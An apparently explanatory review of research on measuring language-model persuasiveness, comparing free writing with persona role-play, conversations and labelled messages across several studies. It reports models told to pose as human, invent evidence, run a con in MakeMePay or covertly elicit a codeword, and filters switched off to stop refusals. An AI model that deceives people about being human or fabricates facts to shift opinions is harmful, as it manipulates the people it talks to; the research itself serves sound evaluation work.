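# Do persuasion tests under a persona show how persuasive a language model is when it writes freely?

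## What persuasion tests measure and what a persona constraint changes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn the patterns of language from a very large body of text and then produce new text. Researchers and developers test how well these models can change people's minds, partly because regulators have begun to ask about this. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, makers of the most capable models commit to assessing risks that include harmful manipulation, as Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) note in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*.

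Persuasion tests vary widely in format. In some, the model writes a single argument in any style. In others, it plays a character, defends a side the experimenter chose, or chats with someone for several turns. A strong result in one of these settings may not hold in the others, so it doesn't by itself show how persuasive the model is in general.

### Persuasion, manipulation and attitude shift

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. They divide it into rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weak points in how someone decides. Deception is manipulation by means of false beliefs. They concede that the line between rational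 persuasion and manipulation is often blurred. Stating only true facts, but choosing just the ones that help, is a borderline case.

Most tests count any change of opinion, whatever method the model used to produce it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, instead counts manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, separately from the effect on participants. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained such a cue when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people's opinions on those policies they shifted.

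The persuader tries to change the persuadee's view. Either can be a person or a language model. Many automated tests use a second model as the persuadee because it is cheap to run and doesn't get tired.

The standard measure of success is the attitude shift, which requires a control group. Suppose 200 residents of a town rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree with a small local tax to pay for evening buses. Half then read an argument for the tax, the other half read something about gardening, and everyone rates the tax again. The first group's average rises from 46 to 55. The second group's rises from 46 to 48 because people answer a question a little differently the second time. The attitude shift is therefore 9 minus 2, or 7 points, rather than the 9 the experimenter would have reported without a control group.

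In real experiments, the control group often does something closer to the treatment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, so both groups had a conversation but only the treatment group was exposed to persuasion.

Percentage points can also measure a difference in the share of people who agree with a claim. In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) describe a propaganda experiment in which roughly 24% of people agreed with an article's thesis without reading any article, compared with 47% of those who had read a human-written version. This 23-point gap is not comparable with a 7-point change in average agreement, although papers report both in "points".

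### Four kinds of outcome

The most common direct outcome in the large experiments is attitude change. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured it as the difference in average opinion between the treated and control groups after the conversation, with 76,977 participants and 707 political issues.

Behaviour is harder to change than attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to British adults about real petitions. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and an email address, and pressed the button to sign. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the signing rate 19.7 percentage points above the control group's. The researchers found no evidence that the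 versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures, so neither outcome can safely be used as a measure of the other.

In a third group of tests, people judge the text or the speaker. They may rate an argument on a scale or pick the more persuasive of two, which is called a pairwise preference. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such picks into one strength score per competitor. These tests measure perceived persuasiveness, which Noels and colleagues class as a proxy because a reader can find a message very persuasive without changing their opinion.

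The last kind of outcome is success under the rules of a game. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist and is scored on how much money a second model agrees to donate. In MakeMeSay, also from OpenAI, the model wins if its partner says a secret codeword without noticing. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating platform on a formal theory of argument, in which a speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own.

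Robinson and colleagues also collected preference votes on excerpts from the same debates, and the debaters' ranking depended on the measure. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine set-ups built on three language models. The nine machine set-ups took the top nine places in the votes, but they did substantially worse under the formal rule, where the students were competitive.

### Anthropic's test of free writing

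*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024 by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is the early template for tests of unconstrained writing. Unconstrained writing here means a single argument, written without any exchange with the reader, by a writer who has no assigned identity and is limited only by the topic, the side and a rough length.

The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people hold hardened views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each, 56 in all. A participant rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. An argument's score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over the three people who read it. For comparison, three human writers per claim wrote arguments of the same length,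 with a bonus for the most persuasive author. The study had 3,832 participants.

Each model wrote under four prompts. The first called for a compelling case that would win over a doubter, and the second called for logical reasoning. The third had the model act as an expert persuasive writer and mix appeals to emotion, logic and character. The fourth allowed it to invent facts and sources. Each model's published score is its average over all four prompts. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the comparison, scored slightly below the human writers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

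So even this test involved some role-play. The human writers worked without constraint, but strictly speaking the models did so under only one prompt in four. Arguments written under the prompt that permitted fabrication were the most persuasive overall, which the average across prompts does not show.

The control condition was also weaker than the one in the bus example. Participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings, which is decent evidence that they were not clicking at random. But this control cannot show how far ratings on an open question would have drifted without any argument, or how many people raised their ratings to seem cooperative, which the researchers themselves noted as a concern. The scale was also coarse. Most participants moved by one step or not at all, and one step on a seven-point scale equals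 about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The study is out of date as a measure of what models can do, but its design is still useful. By June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had tested newer models against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and the models shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. That test used live text conversations, so its result does not directly update the 2024 figure, which was for 250-word arguments.

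### What changes when the model plays a part

A persona constraint is an instruction that the persuader speak as a given character, as a member of a group or as the holder of an assigned position. A test that adds one usually changes other things too. In the bus tax example, suppose the same model takes two tests. In the first, it writes about 250 words in favour of the tax, in any style. In the second, it must play Ray, a retired bus driver, and chat with a resident for ten minutes. As Ray, it types slowly, two or three sentences at a time, cites only figures he could have learned at work, and never admits to being a machine.

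| | Free argument | Ray in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | None | A retired driver with a stake in the buses |
| Format | One text, no reply | Several turns, with answers to objections |
| Message length | About 250 words at once | Two or three sentences |
| Speed | The whole text appears together | A wait before each message |
| Rules of speech | Topic, side and rough length | Plain talk, no statistics, always in character |
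| Willingness | Most models will write it | Some models may decline to pose as a human |

If the free argument shifts residents by 7 points and Ray shifts them by 4, the missing 3 points could come from any row of the table. Equal scores would be just as hard to interpret, because the effects in different rows can cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 3 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. In the 2026 contest with expert debaters, holding the AI to human message length and typing speed reduced its effect by about 4 points. These numbers come from different models and issues, so they can't simply be added together. But they are similar in size and opposite in sign, so a Ray whose identity made no difference could still score close to the free argument by chance. The last row differs from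 the others because a model that refuses to play Ray scores badly however well it can argue.

Published tests also combine a persona with other changes. Robinson and colleagues gave each debater a left-wing or right-wing "political persona". They also restricted which kinds of reply were allowed at each point, capped every turn at five sentences, and switched off the models' content filters to prevent refusals. These choices were sensible for comparing debaters under one set of rules. But the design had no free-writing condition, so it does not show what the persona itself contributed.

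### Whose persona?

The word "persona" is ambiguous because the literature applies it to both the model and its user. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, divide the research into role-playing, where the model takes on an assigned persona, and personalisation, where the model adapts to its user's persona.

The persona in a persuasion test can belong to the persuader or the persuadee, and two studies with almost identical titles show how easy it is to confuse them. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 write political messages using the language and beliefs of a US party, so the persona belongs to the persuader. *Comparing the persuasiveness of humans and large language models in persona-based dialogue*, a University of British Columbia thesis, studies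 persuaders who fit their arguments to the persuadee's persona.

Recent benchmarks mostly follow the second usage. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) supplies 1,000 personas, all of them simulated people for the model to persuade. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) hides the persuadee's profile from the model under test, and revealing it raised scores for persuasive effect by 18.24% on average. Although a search for "persona" and "persuasion" will return this finding, it is about knowing one's audience and has no bearing on whether a model argues better or worse as Ray.

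### Same size, or same order?

Persuasive strength could carry over from a persona test to free writing in two ways. The same model might produce the same size of attitude shift in both settings, or several models might keep the same ranking across both tests.

A persona constraint can change the size of models' effects without changing their ranking, or change their ranking without changing the average effect. Suppose models A, B and C shift attitudes by 9, 7 and 5 points when they write freely. If they shift attitudes by 6, 4 and 2 points under a persona constraint, the ranking is the same but every effect is 3 points smaller. If they instead manage 5, 7 and 9 points, the average effect is still 7 points but the ranking is reversed. The ranking is guaranteed to hold if each model's own effect stays the same, but not if only the average does.

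An official who wants to know how far a model could move voters needs the size of the effect. A developer who wants to know whether a new release is more persuasive than the last one can often rely on how the models rank. Preference votes can help only the developer, because a Bradley-Terry score rates competitors relative to one another and doesn't measure how many percentage points anyone's opinion moved.

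There is already reason to be cautious about how persuasion tests rank models. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models and compared only the rankings, because the scores were on different scales. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation was 0.25. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. However, no human persuadees took part, and the tests differ in far more than persona. In one, the model has to make an existing text more persuasive, and in another it has to carry out a successful swindle. A persona constraint may therefore explain much of the disagreement between the rankings or hardly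 any of it.

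## Testing the effect of an assigned identity

To find out what an identity adds to persuasion, an experimenter has to change only the identity. In the bus tax example, the same model would write two 250-word arguments for the tax, one as Ray and one with no role, and two similar groups of residents would each read one. Few experiments do this and then measure human attitudes. The clearest is *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, by Hackenburg, Ibrahim, Tappin and Tsakiris, which appeared online in July 2025. Its comparison is unusually clean, but it tested only GPT-4, in late 2023, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do in a role.

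### GPT-4 as a fellow partisan

The researchers had reason to expect that an assigned identity would affect how persuasive the model was. People tend to be easier to persuade when the speaker seems similar to them, and earlier work on US politics had found that advocates of a policy can win over a party's voters by appealing to that party's moral values. A model that wrote like a fellow Democrat or Republican might be more persuasive for both reasons.

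The experiment had 4,955 American participants, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. It covered three statements that divide the parties: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. Participants read one message about each statement. All three messages came from the same kind of author, and either all supported the statements or all opposed them. After each message, participants answered several questions about the issue on scales from 0 to 100. A control group answered the questions without reading any messages.

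GPT-4 wrote under two sets of instructions. In the role-play version, it had to adopt the language and beliefs of a "partisan American Democrat" or a "partisan American Republican" and choose arguments that such a person would find persuasive, even for a position the party usually opposes. It was not allowed to reveal its party or refer to liberals or conservatives. In the other version, it had no political role. In both versions, it had to try to pass as human, so even the version without a political role involved some role-play.

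Both versions also set a target of about 187 words, the average length of the messages that eight professional political consultants wrote for comparison. The role-play messages averaged 172 to 174 words and the others averaged 171, so length can't explain a difference between them.

The role is aligned when GPT-4 writes as a Republican for a Republican reader, and misaligned when it writes as a Democrat for the same reader. The most important comparison here is between the aligned role and no role, because the aligned role is the persona most likely to outperform an ordinary prompt.

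### What the estimates rule out

Across the three issues, the aligned role made no significant difference. The estimated difference was 1.23 points when the messages argued for the statement (P = 0.258) and 1.28 points when they argued against it (P = 0.244). A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the role had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant when the P-value is below 0.05.

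Both estimates are small and positive, but only the first favours role-play. Each is a difference in support for the statement, and a message that argues against a statement is supposed to lower that support. The second estimate, +1.28, therefore means that readers of the role-play version ended up more supportive than readers of the plain version, so the role-play version was less persuasive. The caption to the paper's chart of these results also says that, for messages against a statement, only a negative number favours the role.

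The comparisons with the consultants confirm this reading. When GPT-4 argued against a statement, it lowered support by 2.35 points more than the consultants did if it had no role, but by only 1.08 points more if it had the aligned role. The difference of 1.27 points matches the reported 1.28 apart from rounding.

In the table, the sign is reversed for messages against a statement, so a positive number always means that messages were more persuasive with the aligned role than with no role.

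| Issue | Arguing for the statement | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | +2.55 (P = 0.024) | −2.44 (P = 0.086) |
| Deportation is a good solution | +1.48 (P = 0.307) | −1.06 (P = 0.294) |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 (P = 0.835) | −0.33 (P = 0.841) |
| All three issues | +1.23 (P = 0.258) | −1.28 (P = 0.244) |

Only one of the six results for single issues has a P-value below 0.05, and it does not pass the stricter threshold of 0.008 that the researchers used because they ran several tests. The other result on rigged elections is similar in size, as they say, but in the opposite direction. Readers of the role-play messages ended up slightly more inclined to think elections are rigged, whichever side the message took. A general gain in persuasive skill would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which may well be noise.

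The non-significant result does not show that the role had no effect. A P-value of 0.258 puts the estimate of 1.23 points about 1.13 standard errors from zero, which implies a standard error of about 1.09 points and a rough 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.4. The data are therefore compatible with the role lowering persuasion by nearly a point or raising it by more than three. GPT-4 without a role beat the consultants by 3.01 points when it argued for a statement, so this comparison could have missed an effect as large as that lead.

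For messages against a statement, the range runs from about −3.4 to 0.9. Different people read the messages for and against, so the two estimates can be averaged. The average is almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.5 to 1.5. This is better evidence that the partisan role had little effect overall, though the average could also be near zero if the role helped in one direction and hurt in the other. To show that two conditions are practically equal, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would ignore before the study starts, then recruit enough people for the whole interval to fit within that limit.

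The aligned role beat the misaligned one by 4.26 points in messages claiming that elections are rigged, and by 3.69 points in messages against vaccine mandates. Both results passed the stricter threshold. The other four comparisons showed no significant gap. In the vaccine case, the aligned role did no better than no role, so the gap must come mostly from the misaligned role, which seems to have done about 4 points worse than GPT-4 with no role. That figure is approximate because it combines results from two separate statistical models.

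Still, it is a reason for caution when every reader gets the same character. Ray might appeal to bus passengers and put off people who drive to work. If his argument scores below the one the model writes freely, the character may suit the audience poorly, and a different character might not have lowered the score.

The consultants are a less useful benchmark than they seem, because all eight were Democrats. GPT-4 in the aligned role beat them by 4.24 points when arguing for the statements, but its advantage appeared only in right-leaning messages, and the two were about equally persuasive on left-leaning ones. The consultants may have been worse at arguing for things they did not believe. They probably didn't put in less effort, since their right-leaning messages were about the usual length.

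### Checking that readers noticed the persona

After each set of attitude questions, the researchers asked readers to guess the writer's party. Readers of the role-play messages named the assigned party only 46% of the time, though they had several options, including "independent", so random guessing would have been right less than half the time. The supplement to *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* allows a more informative comparison, with messages GPT-4 wrote without a role. When GPT-4 wrote as a Democrat, 51.1% of guesses were "Democrat", compared with 44.8% when it had no role. When it wrote as a Republican, 41.6% of guesses were "Republican", compared with 35.4% without a role. Each role therefore raised the share of guesses naming the assigned party by only about 6 percentage points.

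With a change that small, the experiment could miss a large effect of identity. Suppose readers' attitudes shift 10 points more when they take the writer for a fellow partisan, and the role has no other effect. If the role changes the perceived party for 6 in every 100 readers, the average shift rises by 0.6 points, far too little for this experiment to detect.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have modeled partisans' beliefs inaccurately, or that its training had reduced each party to one typical opinion, which would make the role-play sound stereotyped. Their ban on party cues must also have made the role harder to spot. They acknowledge that a real influence campaign could use such cues openly and might have larger effects. The position a message defends is probably also a strong clue to party, so a text claiming that elections are rigged is likely to sound Republican whatever role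 its writer was playing.

Telling GPT-4 to write like a partisan, without letting it say it was one, made little difference to how much it persuaded people. The experiment barely tested whether readers are persuaded more by someone they recognise as one of their own. A persona test can't separate these two effects unless it checks whether readers noticed the identity. If Ray and the free argument both shift residents by 7 points, his identity may be irrelevant, or the residents may never have noticed that they were talking to a bus driver.

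The check is easy to run. After the residents have rated the tax, the experimenter asks them what they think their partner does for a living, and asks the group that had no Ray the same question. The second group is essential because, without it, the 51.1% who guessed "Democrat" would make the role seem fairly successful, even though nearly 45% guessed the same when there was no role.

Analysing only the people who noticed the persona spoils the experiment, because random assignment made the full groups comparable and the people who notice are not a random part of them. They may read more carefully or care more about the topic, and either could affect how much their opinions change. If some people miss the persona, making it more obvious is a better remedy.

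### Other personas and debates between models

An assigned identity can also be a personality rather than a party. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which people talked to models with an extrovert or an introvert personality. They rated the two as almost equally persuasive, at 3.63 and 3.58. But this comparison doesn't show whether either persona is more persuasive than no persona, since both could be better or worse than the model's ordinary style by the same amount. The scores are also only ratings of persuasiveness, which in this experiment differed substantially from how people's opinions changed.

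Researchers can test far more personas without human participants. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) created 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and assigned them to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pairs of personas that started on opposite sides debated real-life relationship dilemmas for up to five rounds. The 131 dilemmas were ones in which human judges had disagreed about who was to blame. After each turn, the speaker rated who was more at fault on a scale from 1 to 5, and the debate ended early if the ratings converged.

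Personas did affect the outcome. Debates involving libertarian personas ended in agreement more often than those involving authoritarian ones, and open or agreeable personalities also reached agreement more often. But agreement is a poor measure of persuasive strength, because one side can reach it by giving in. Liu and colleagues therefore also recorded how often, in debates that ended in agreement, a persona ended with the answer it had started with. The less open and less agreeable personas tended to do so more often.

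This is weaker evidence than the partisan experiment on the question of transfer. The model being persuaded also has a persona, so the result depends on how a model portrays an agreeable or authoritarian person's response. A persona changes how a model argues and how readily it yields, and both affect the score. The comparison without a persona covered only the models' first judgements of the dilemmas, so it can't show whether a persona makes a model more persuasive.

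The findings were consistent across three of the four models, but the fourth, Qwen3-235B, showed notable differences. The same personas may therefore affect some models differently from others, which matters for ranking them. The partisan experiment can't test this because it used only one model.

### Personas fade in long conversations

In a single message, the model has to keep up its role for a few paragraphs. A conversation is harder, because the instruction to be Ray comes at the start and gets further away with every round of one question and one reply. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to a persona over more than 100 rounds.

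They tested seven models from four families, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller models that anyone can download. The eight personas were fictional characters, such as the boastful hunter Gaston, the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each model had two types of conversation. In one, it was interviewed about the character, with questions like "What is your favorite book or author?". In the other, it answered ordinary requests that real users had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The models also had both types of conversation without a persona.

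To see how replies changed with the length of the preceding conversation, the researchers then cut off each conversation's history at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full conversation, and asked the model the same test questions after each one. A separate language model graded how well the replies fitted the character's knowledge and style, and whether they stayed in character. One of the researchers graded 250 items by hand as a check, and the two sets of grades agreed substantially.

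All three measures fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further in the conversations made up of ordinary requests. The models drifted back towards the way they wrote without a persona, rather than becoming erratic. At the start, certain words and phrases clearly distinguished text written with a persona from text written without one. For example, Gaston used "magnificent", while the model without a role was more likely to mention being an AI. By the last round, the number of these distinguishing patterns had dropped by 41.27% (95% interval 36.50% to 45.73%). Larger models stayed in character better, but even the largest drifted. The conversations were well within the amount of text that each model could take in at once, so running out of room for the instruction does not explain the drift.

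Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not measure persuasion, but a fading persona could still distort a persuasion test. If Ray starts out talking about his old bus route but is explaining municipal finance in tidy paragraphs by the fortieth message, his final score would reflect both the bus driver persona and the model's usual writing. It might well be close to the score for unconstrained writing, because the persona would have little effect by the end.

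Fading is a more serious problem in longer tests. A conversation of more than 100 rounds is longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot use. Ray's ten-minute chat would have perhaps ten rounds, so fading should be modest. It might be faster for a persuader, because the personas faded fastest when the models had tasks to do, although those tasks changed with every question and a persuader's stays the same. An experimenter can find out by grading all of Ray's messages, not only the first few, for how well they stay in character.

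Fading also affects compliance with harmful requests. At the start of the conversations, the models with personas were more likely to comply than the same models without them, but this gap narrowed as the conversations continued. A model that complies with a manipulative role-play at first may therefore become less likely to do so later.

### Believing that the partner is human

Ray's persona also includes the claim that he is a person, and this could matter more than his job. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that separate the belief that the persuader is a person from everything else about the persuader. The primary paper, by Tomaino and Jung, appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* the same year.

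Participants chatted about a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed that their partner was an AI chatbot, and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote every reply, and its task was to move the participant towards the opposite view. The people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

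Tomaino attributes this to what people expect of a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Arguing with it therefore seemed pointless. But arguing makes people come up with reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. Participants who believed they were facing an AI argued less. Their messages contained fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer reasons in defence of their own position.

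The researchers tested the explanation in further experiments. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued with it more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message that they could not answer.

That last result fits an earlier experiment on single messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They took the policies from the claims in Anthropic's 2024 test, and GPT-4o wrote one message for each. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had written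 it, and the rest saw no label.

Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. There was no control group, so some of the rise may be drift, but drift should affect all the label groups alike. The labels made no significant difference. Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval −2.89 to 0.80), and the results with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.11 points.

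The labels registered, unlike the party roles in the GPT-4 experiment. In the AI group 94.6% of participants believed the label, as did 89.3% in the human group. This makes the null result more informative, but it doesn't prove that the labels have equal effects, because the interval includes an advantage of almost 3 points for the human label. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who hadn't believed their label, the AI label's disadvantage grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance (P = 0.063). But this removed about twice as large a share of the human group as of the AI group, so the remaining groups were no longer quite comparable.

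Together, these experiments suggest that the belief matters when people can answer back but has little effect when they can only read. Other findings don't fit this explanation neatly. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports on experiments in which a chatbot, in conversation, talked people out of conspiracy theories and other questionable ideas. The change did not depend on whether people saw their partner as a machine or a person. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, researchers who had shifted even strongly held beliefs with ChatGPT likewise report little evidence that its identity as an AI was responsible.

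The topic may explain the difference. People can weigh specific evidence against a conspiracy theory regardless of who supplies it, whereas a preference for morning exercise depends more on reasons they think up themselves. No experiment described here varies both the topic and the supposed partner, so this is a guess.

Some evidence also supports Tomaino's side. The magazine Reason describes a 2025 debate experiment in which people moved further towards their opponent's position when they believed the opponent was an AI. But the participants were guessing, and those who came to agree with an opponent may have decided afterwards that it was an AI, perhaps because losing to one is less embarrassing. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, the researchers Lu and Tormala link attributing a message to AI with greater openness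 to opposing views. People can be more open to a view without adopting it, so this finding doesn't contradict the null result for labels.

If Tomaino's explanation is right, claiming to be human makes Ray less persuasive in the chat, because residents would argue with a retired driver but wouldn't bother to argue with a chatbot. The claim wouldn't weaken a leaflet under his name, and it can't affect the free argument, whose readers can't reply either. The two tests could then give different results even if the model argued equally well in both and nobody cared that Ray used to drive a bus.

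## Comparing a conversation with a standalone argument

Ray's chat differs from the free argument in format as well as identity, and a conversation may be more persuasive than a single text whoever is doing the persuading. An experimenter can measure the effect of format by having one model argue for the same positions in both ways. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a large 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, makes this comparison with GPT-4o and with GPT-4.5. Both models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how persuasive current models are, but the gap between the formats is still informative.

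### One model in two formats

The participants, all adults in the UK, answered three questions about a policy, each on a scale from 0 to 100: how far they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Some then chatted with the model, others read a 200-word message it had written, and a control group saw no persuasive material. Everyone then answered the questions again. People could leave the chat after two turns and still collect their fixed payment, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

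The 200-word message comes close to unconstrained writing. The prompt gave the model a position, a length and an instruction not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. In both formats, the model had information about the reader in about half the cases, so tailoring can't explain a difference between the formats.

GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 2.94 points more in conversation than with its standalone message (95% interval 1.45 to 4.43). For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (2.55 to 4.65). Adding each difference to the effect of that model's message gives the implied effect of the conversation.

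| Model | Message against control | Gain from conversation | Implied effect of conversation | Gain as a share of the message's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 | 9.0 | 48% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 | 10.5 | 52% |

The paper reports a relative gain of 41% for GPT-4o, but its other numbers give 48% (2.94 out of 6.1). The 52% it reports for GPT-4.5 is consistent with its other numbers. A few participants dropped out before giving a final rating. When the researchers assumed that these people hadn't changed their minds, the gains were 3.09 and 3.44 points, so dropout doesn't explain the result.

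A month later, the researchers contacted the people in the GPT-4o experiment again. Among those who returned, the effect of the conversation had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17, so 36% remained. In a second round of GPT-4o conversations, on a wider range of issues, 42% remained. The effect of the message had fallen from 6.05 points to 3.00, so about half remained.

After a month, the conversation's advantage had shrunk from nearly 3 points to less than 0.2. The later estimate is uncertain by almost 2 points in either direction, so a modest lasting advantage is possible, but the shrinkage was statistically significant (P = 0.019). Adding 3 points for the conversation may therefore overstate how much a chatbot would affect an election several weeks away. The follow-up did not include GPT-4.5, whose initial advantage was larger.

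### What else changes with the format

The most obvious advantage of a conversation is that the persuader can answer objections. If a resident tells Ray that no bus runs near her street, he can reply that the tax would pay for a new evening route two roads away. Someone writing a leaflet would have to guess her objection in advance.

But the resident also spends longer on the subject. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, and the average conversation in the experiment took nine minutes. The model also writes more over seven turns than in one short message, so she probably sees more facts and reasons. A 1,000-word leaflet might also have mentioned the new route, along with answers to several objections she didn't have.

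The 2.94 and 3.60 points are therefore the combined effect of replies, time and extra material. To isolate the effect of replies, the experimenters would have needed a group that read about as much text, with about as many facts, but couldn't answer back, and they had no such group. Their analysis suggests that the extra information accounted for much of the effect, because the versions of the conversation with more fact-checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. If so, the gap might be much smaller with a long standalone argument, and might disappear with a chat partner limited to two or three short sentences at a time.

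The gain may also be smaller for a persona like Ray, who claims to be human. The participants had read a consent form saying they might talk to an AI. In Tomaino's experiments, people were harder to persuade in a chat when they thought their partner was human.

### Instructions that fix a manner of speaking

In the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues also varied only the style of persuasion while keeping the format the same. They gave the model one of eight prompts at random in each conversation. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The other seven each prescribed a strategy, and the table compares each with the basic prompt, averaged over the experiments.

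| Strategy | What the model had to do | Difference from the basic prompt, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other six strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Pile up varied arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that similar people and respected figures agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about other people | −0.02 |
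| Moral reframing | Find out the person's values and argue from them | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, argue afterwards | −1.53 |

The information prompt shifted attitudes by 10.60 points relative to the control group, and the basic prompt shifted them by 8.34. Claims were less accurate under the information prompt. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, an automated fact-checker rated 62% of them as accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

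All seven strategy prompts told the model to adopt "the role of a canvasser", yet the results ranged over nearly 4 points. A persona test usually fixes both who the persuader is and how the persuader talks. These results suggest that how the persuader talks can matter a great deal even when the role stays the same. If Ray does badly, his ban on statistics is at least as plausible a cause as his career on the buses.

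The two strategies that did worse than the basic prompt both start with questions. The deep canvassing prompt told the model to draw out the person's views before bringing in evidence, and the moral reframing prompt told it to explore the person's values first. That leaves less room for argument in a conversation of about seven turns, which may be why these strategies did worse, but the experiment didn't vary when the model introduced its arguments. The researchers also point out that people may be less receptive to such strategies from an AI, so the result doesn't show that the strategies work poorly for human canvassers.

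Deep canvassing did especially badly in the last of the three experiments, where it shifted attitudes by 3.47 points less than the basic prompt. In the same experiment, GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points more persuasive in conversation than in its 200-word message. That gain is an average over all eight prompts, and deep canvassing came out 3.3 points below that average. If deep canvassing affected GPT-4.5 as much as it affected the four models together, GPT-4.5 would have gained only about 0.3 points from conversation when it had to listen first. Telling a model how to converse can apparently cancel nearly all the benefit of conversation.

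Requiring a particular strategy can also make a model more persuasive. The model that could choose among the strategies was less persuasive than the model that had to use information, so it evidently didn't choose as well as it might have. The style a model uses when it writes freely is therefore not necessarily its most persuasive one, and a persona that makes it talk like a well-briefed policy analyst could raise its score above what it gets with no persona.

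In the second experiment, the researchers had Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, play "an unscrupulous canvasser" who could make up evidence. It made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary information prompt, but its effect on attitudes was 0.73 points smaller, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.157). Allowing the model to invent facts did make it more persuasive in Anthropic's 2024 test, but none of the other prompts in that test told the model to include as many facts as it could.

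The role and strategies could also affect the comparison of formats, because the 200-word messages came from a model with neither, while seven out of eight conversations had both. But the effects of the good and bad strategies roughly cancel out. Averaged over all eight prompts, the conversations were about 0.3 points more persuasive than those under the basic prompt alone in the first experiment, and about 0.1 points less persuasive in the third. If those averages also hold for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 individually, a conversation with no canvasser role would have beaten the message by about 2.6 and 3.7 points, respectively. The role therefore probably doesn't explain why conversations were more persuasive.

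### An experiment that found no gain

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024, they ran two experiments in the United States with GPT-4, one on immigration (1,862 participants) and one on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 participants). GPT-4 argued against each participant's position. The researchers meant to assign neutral participants to a side at random, but a programming error in the immigration experiment gave all of them arguments for more immigration.

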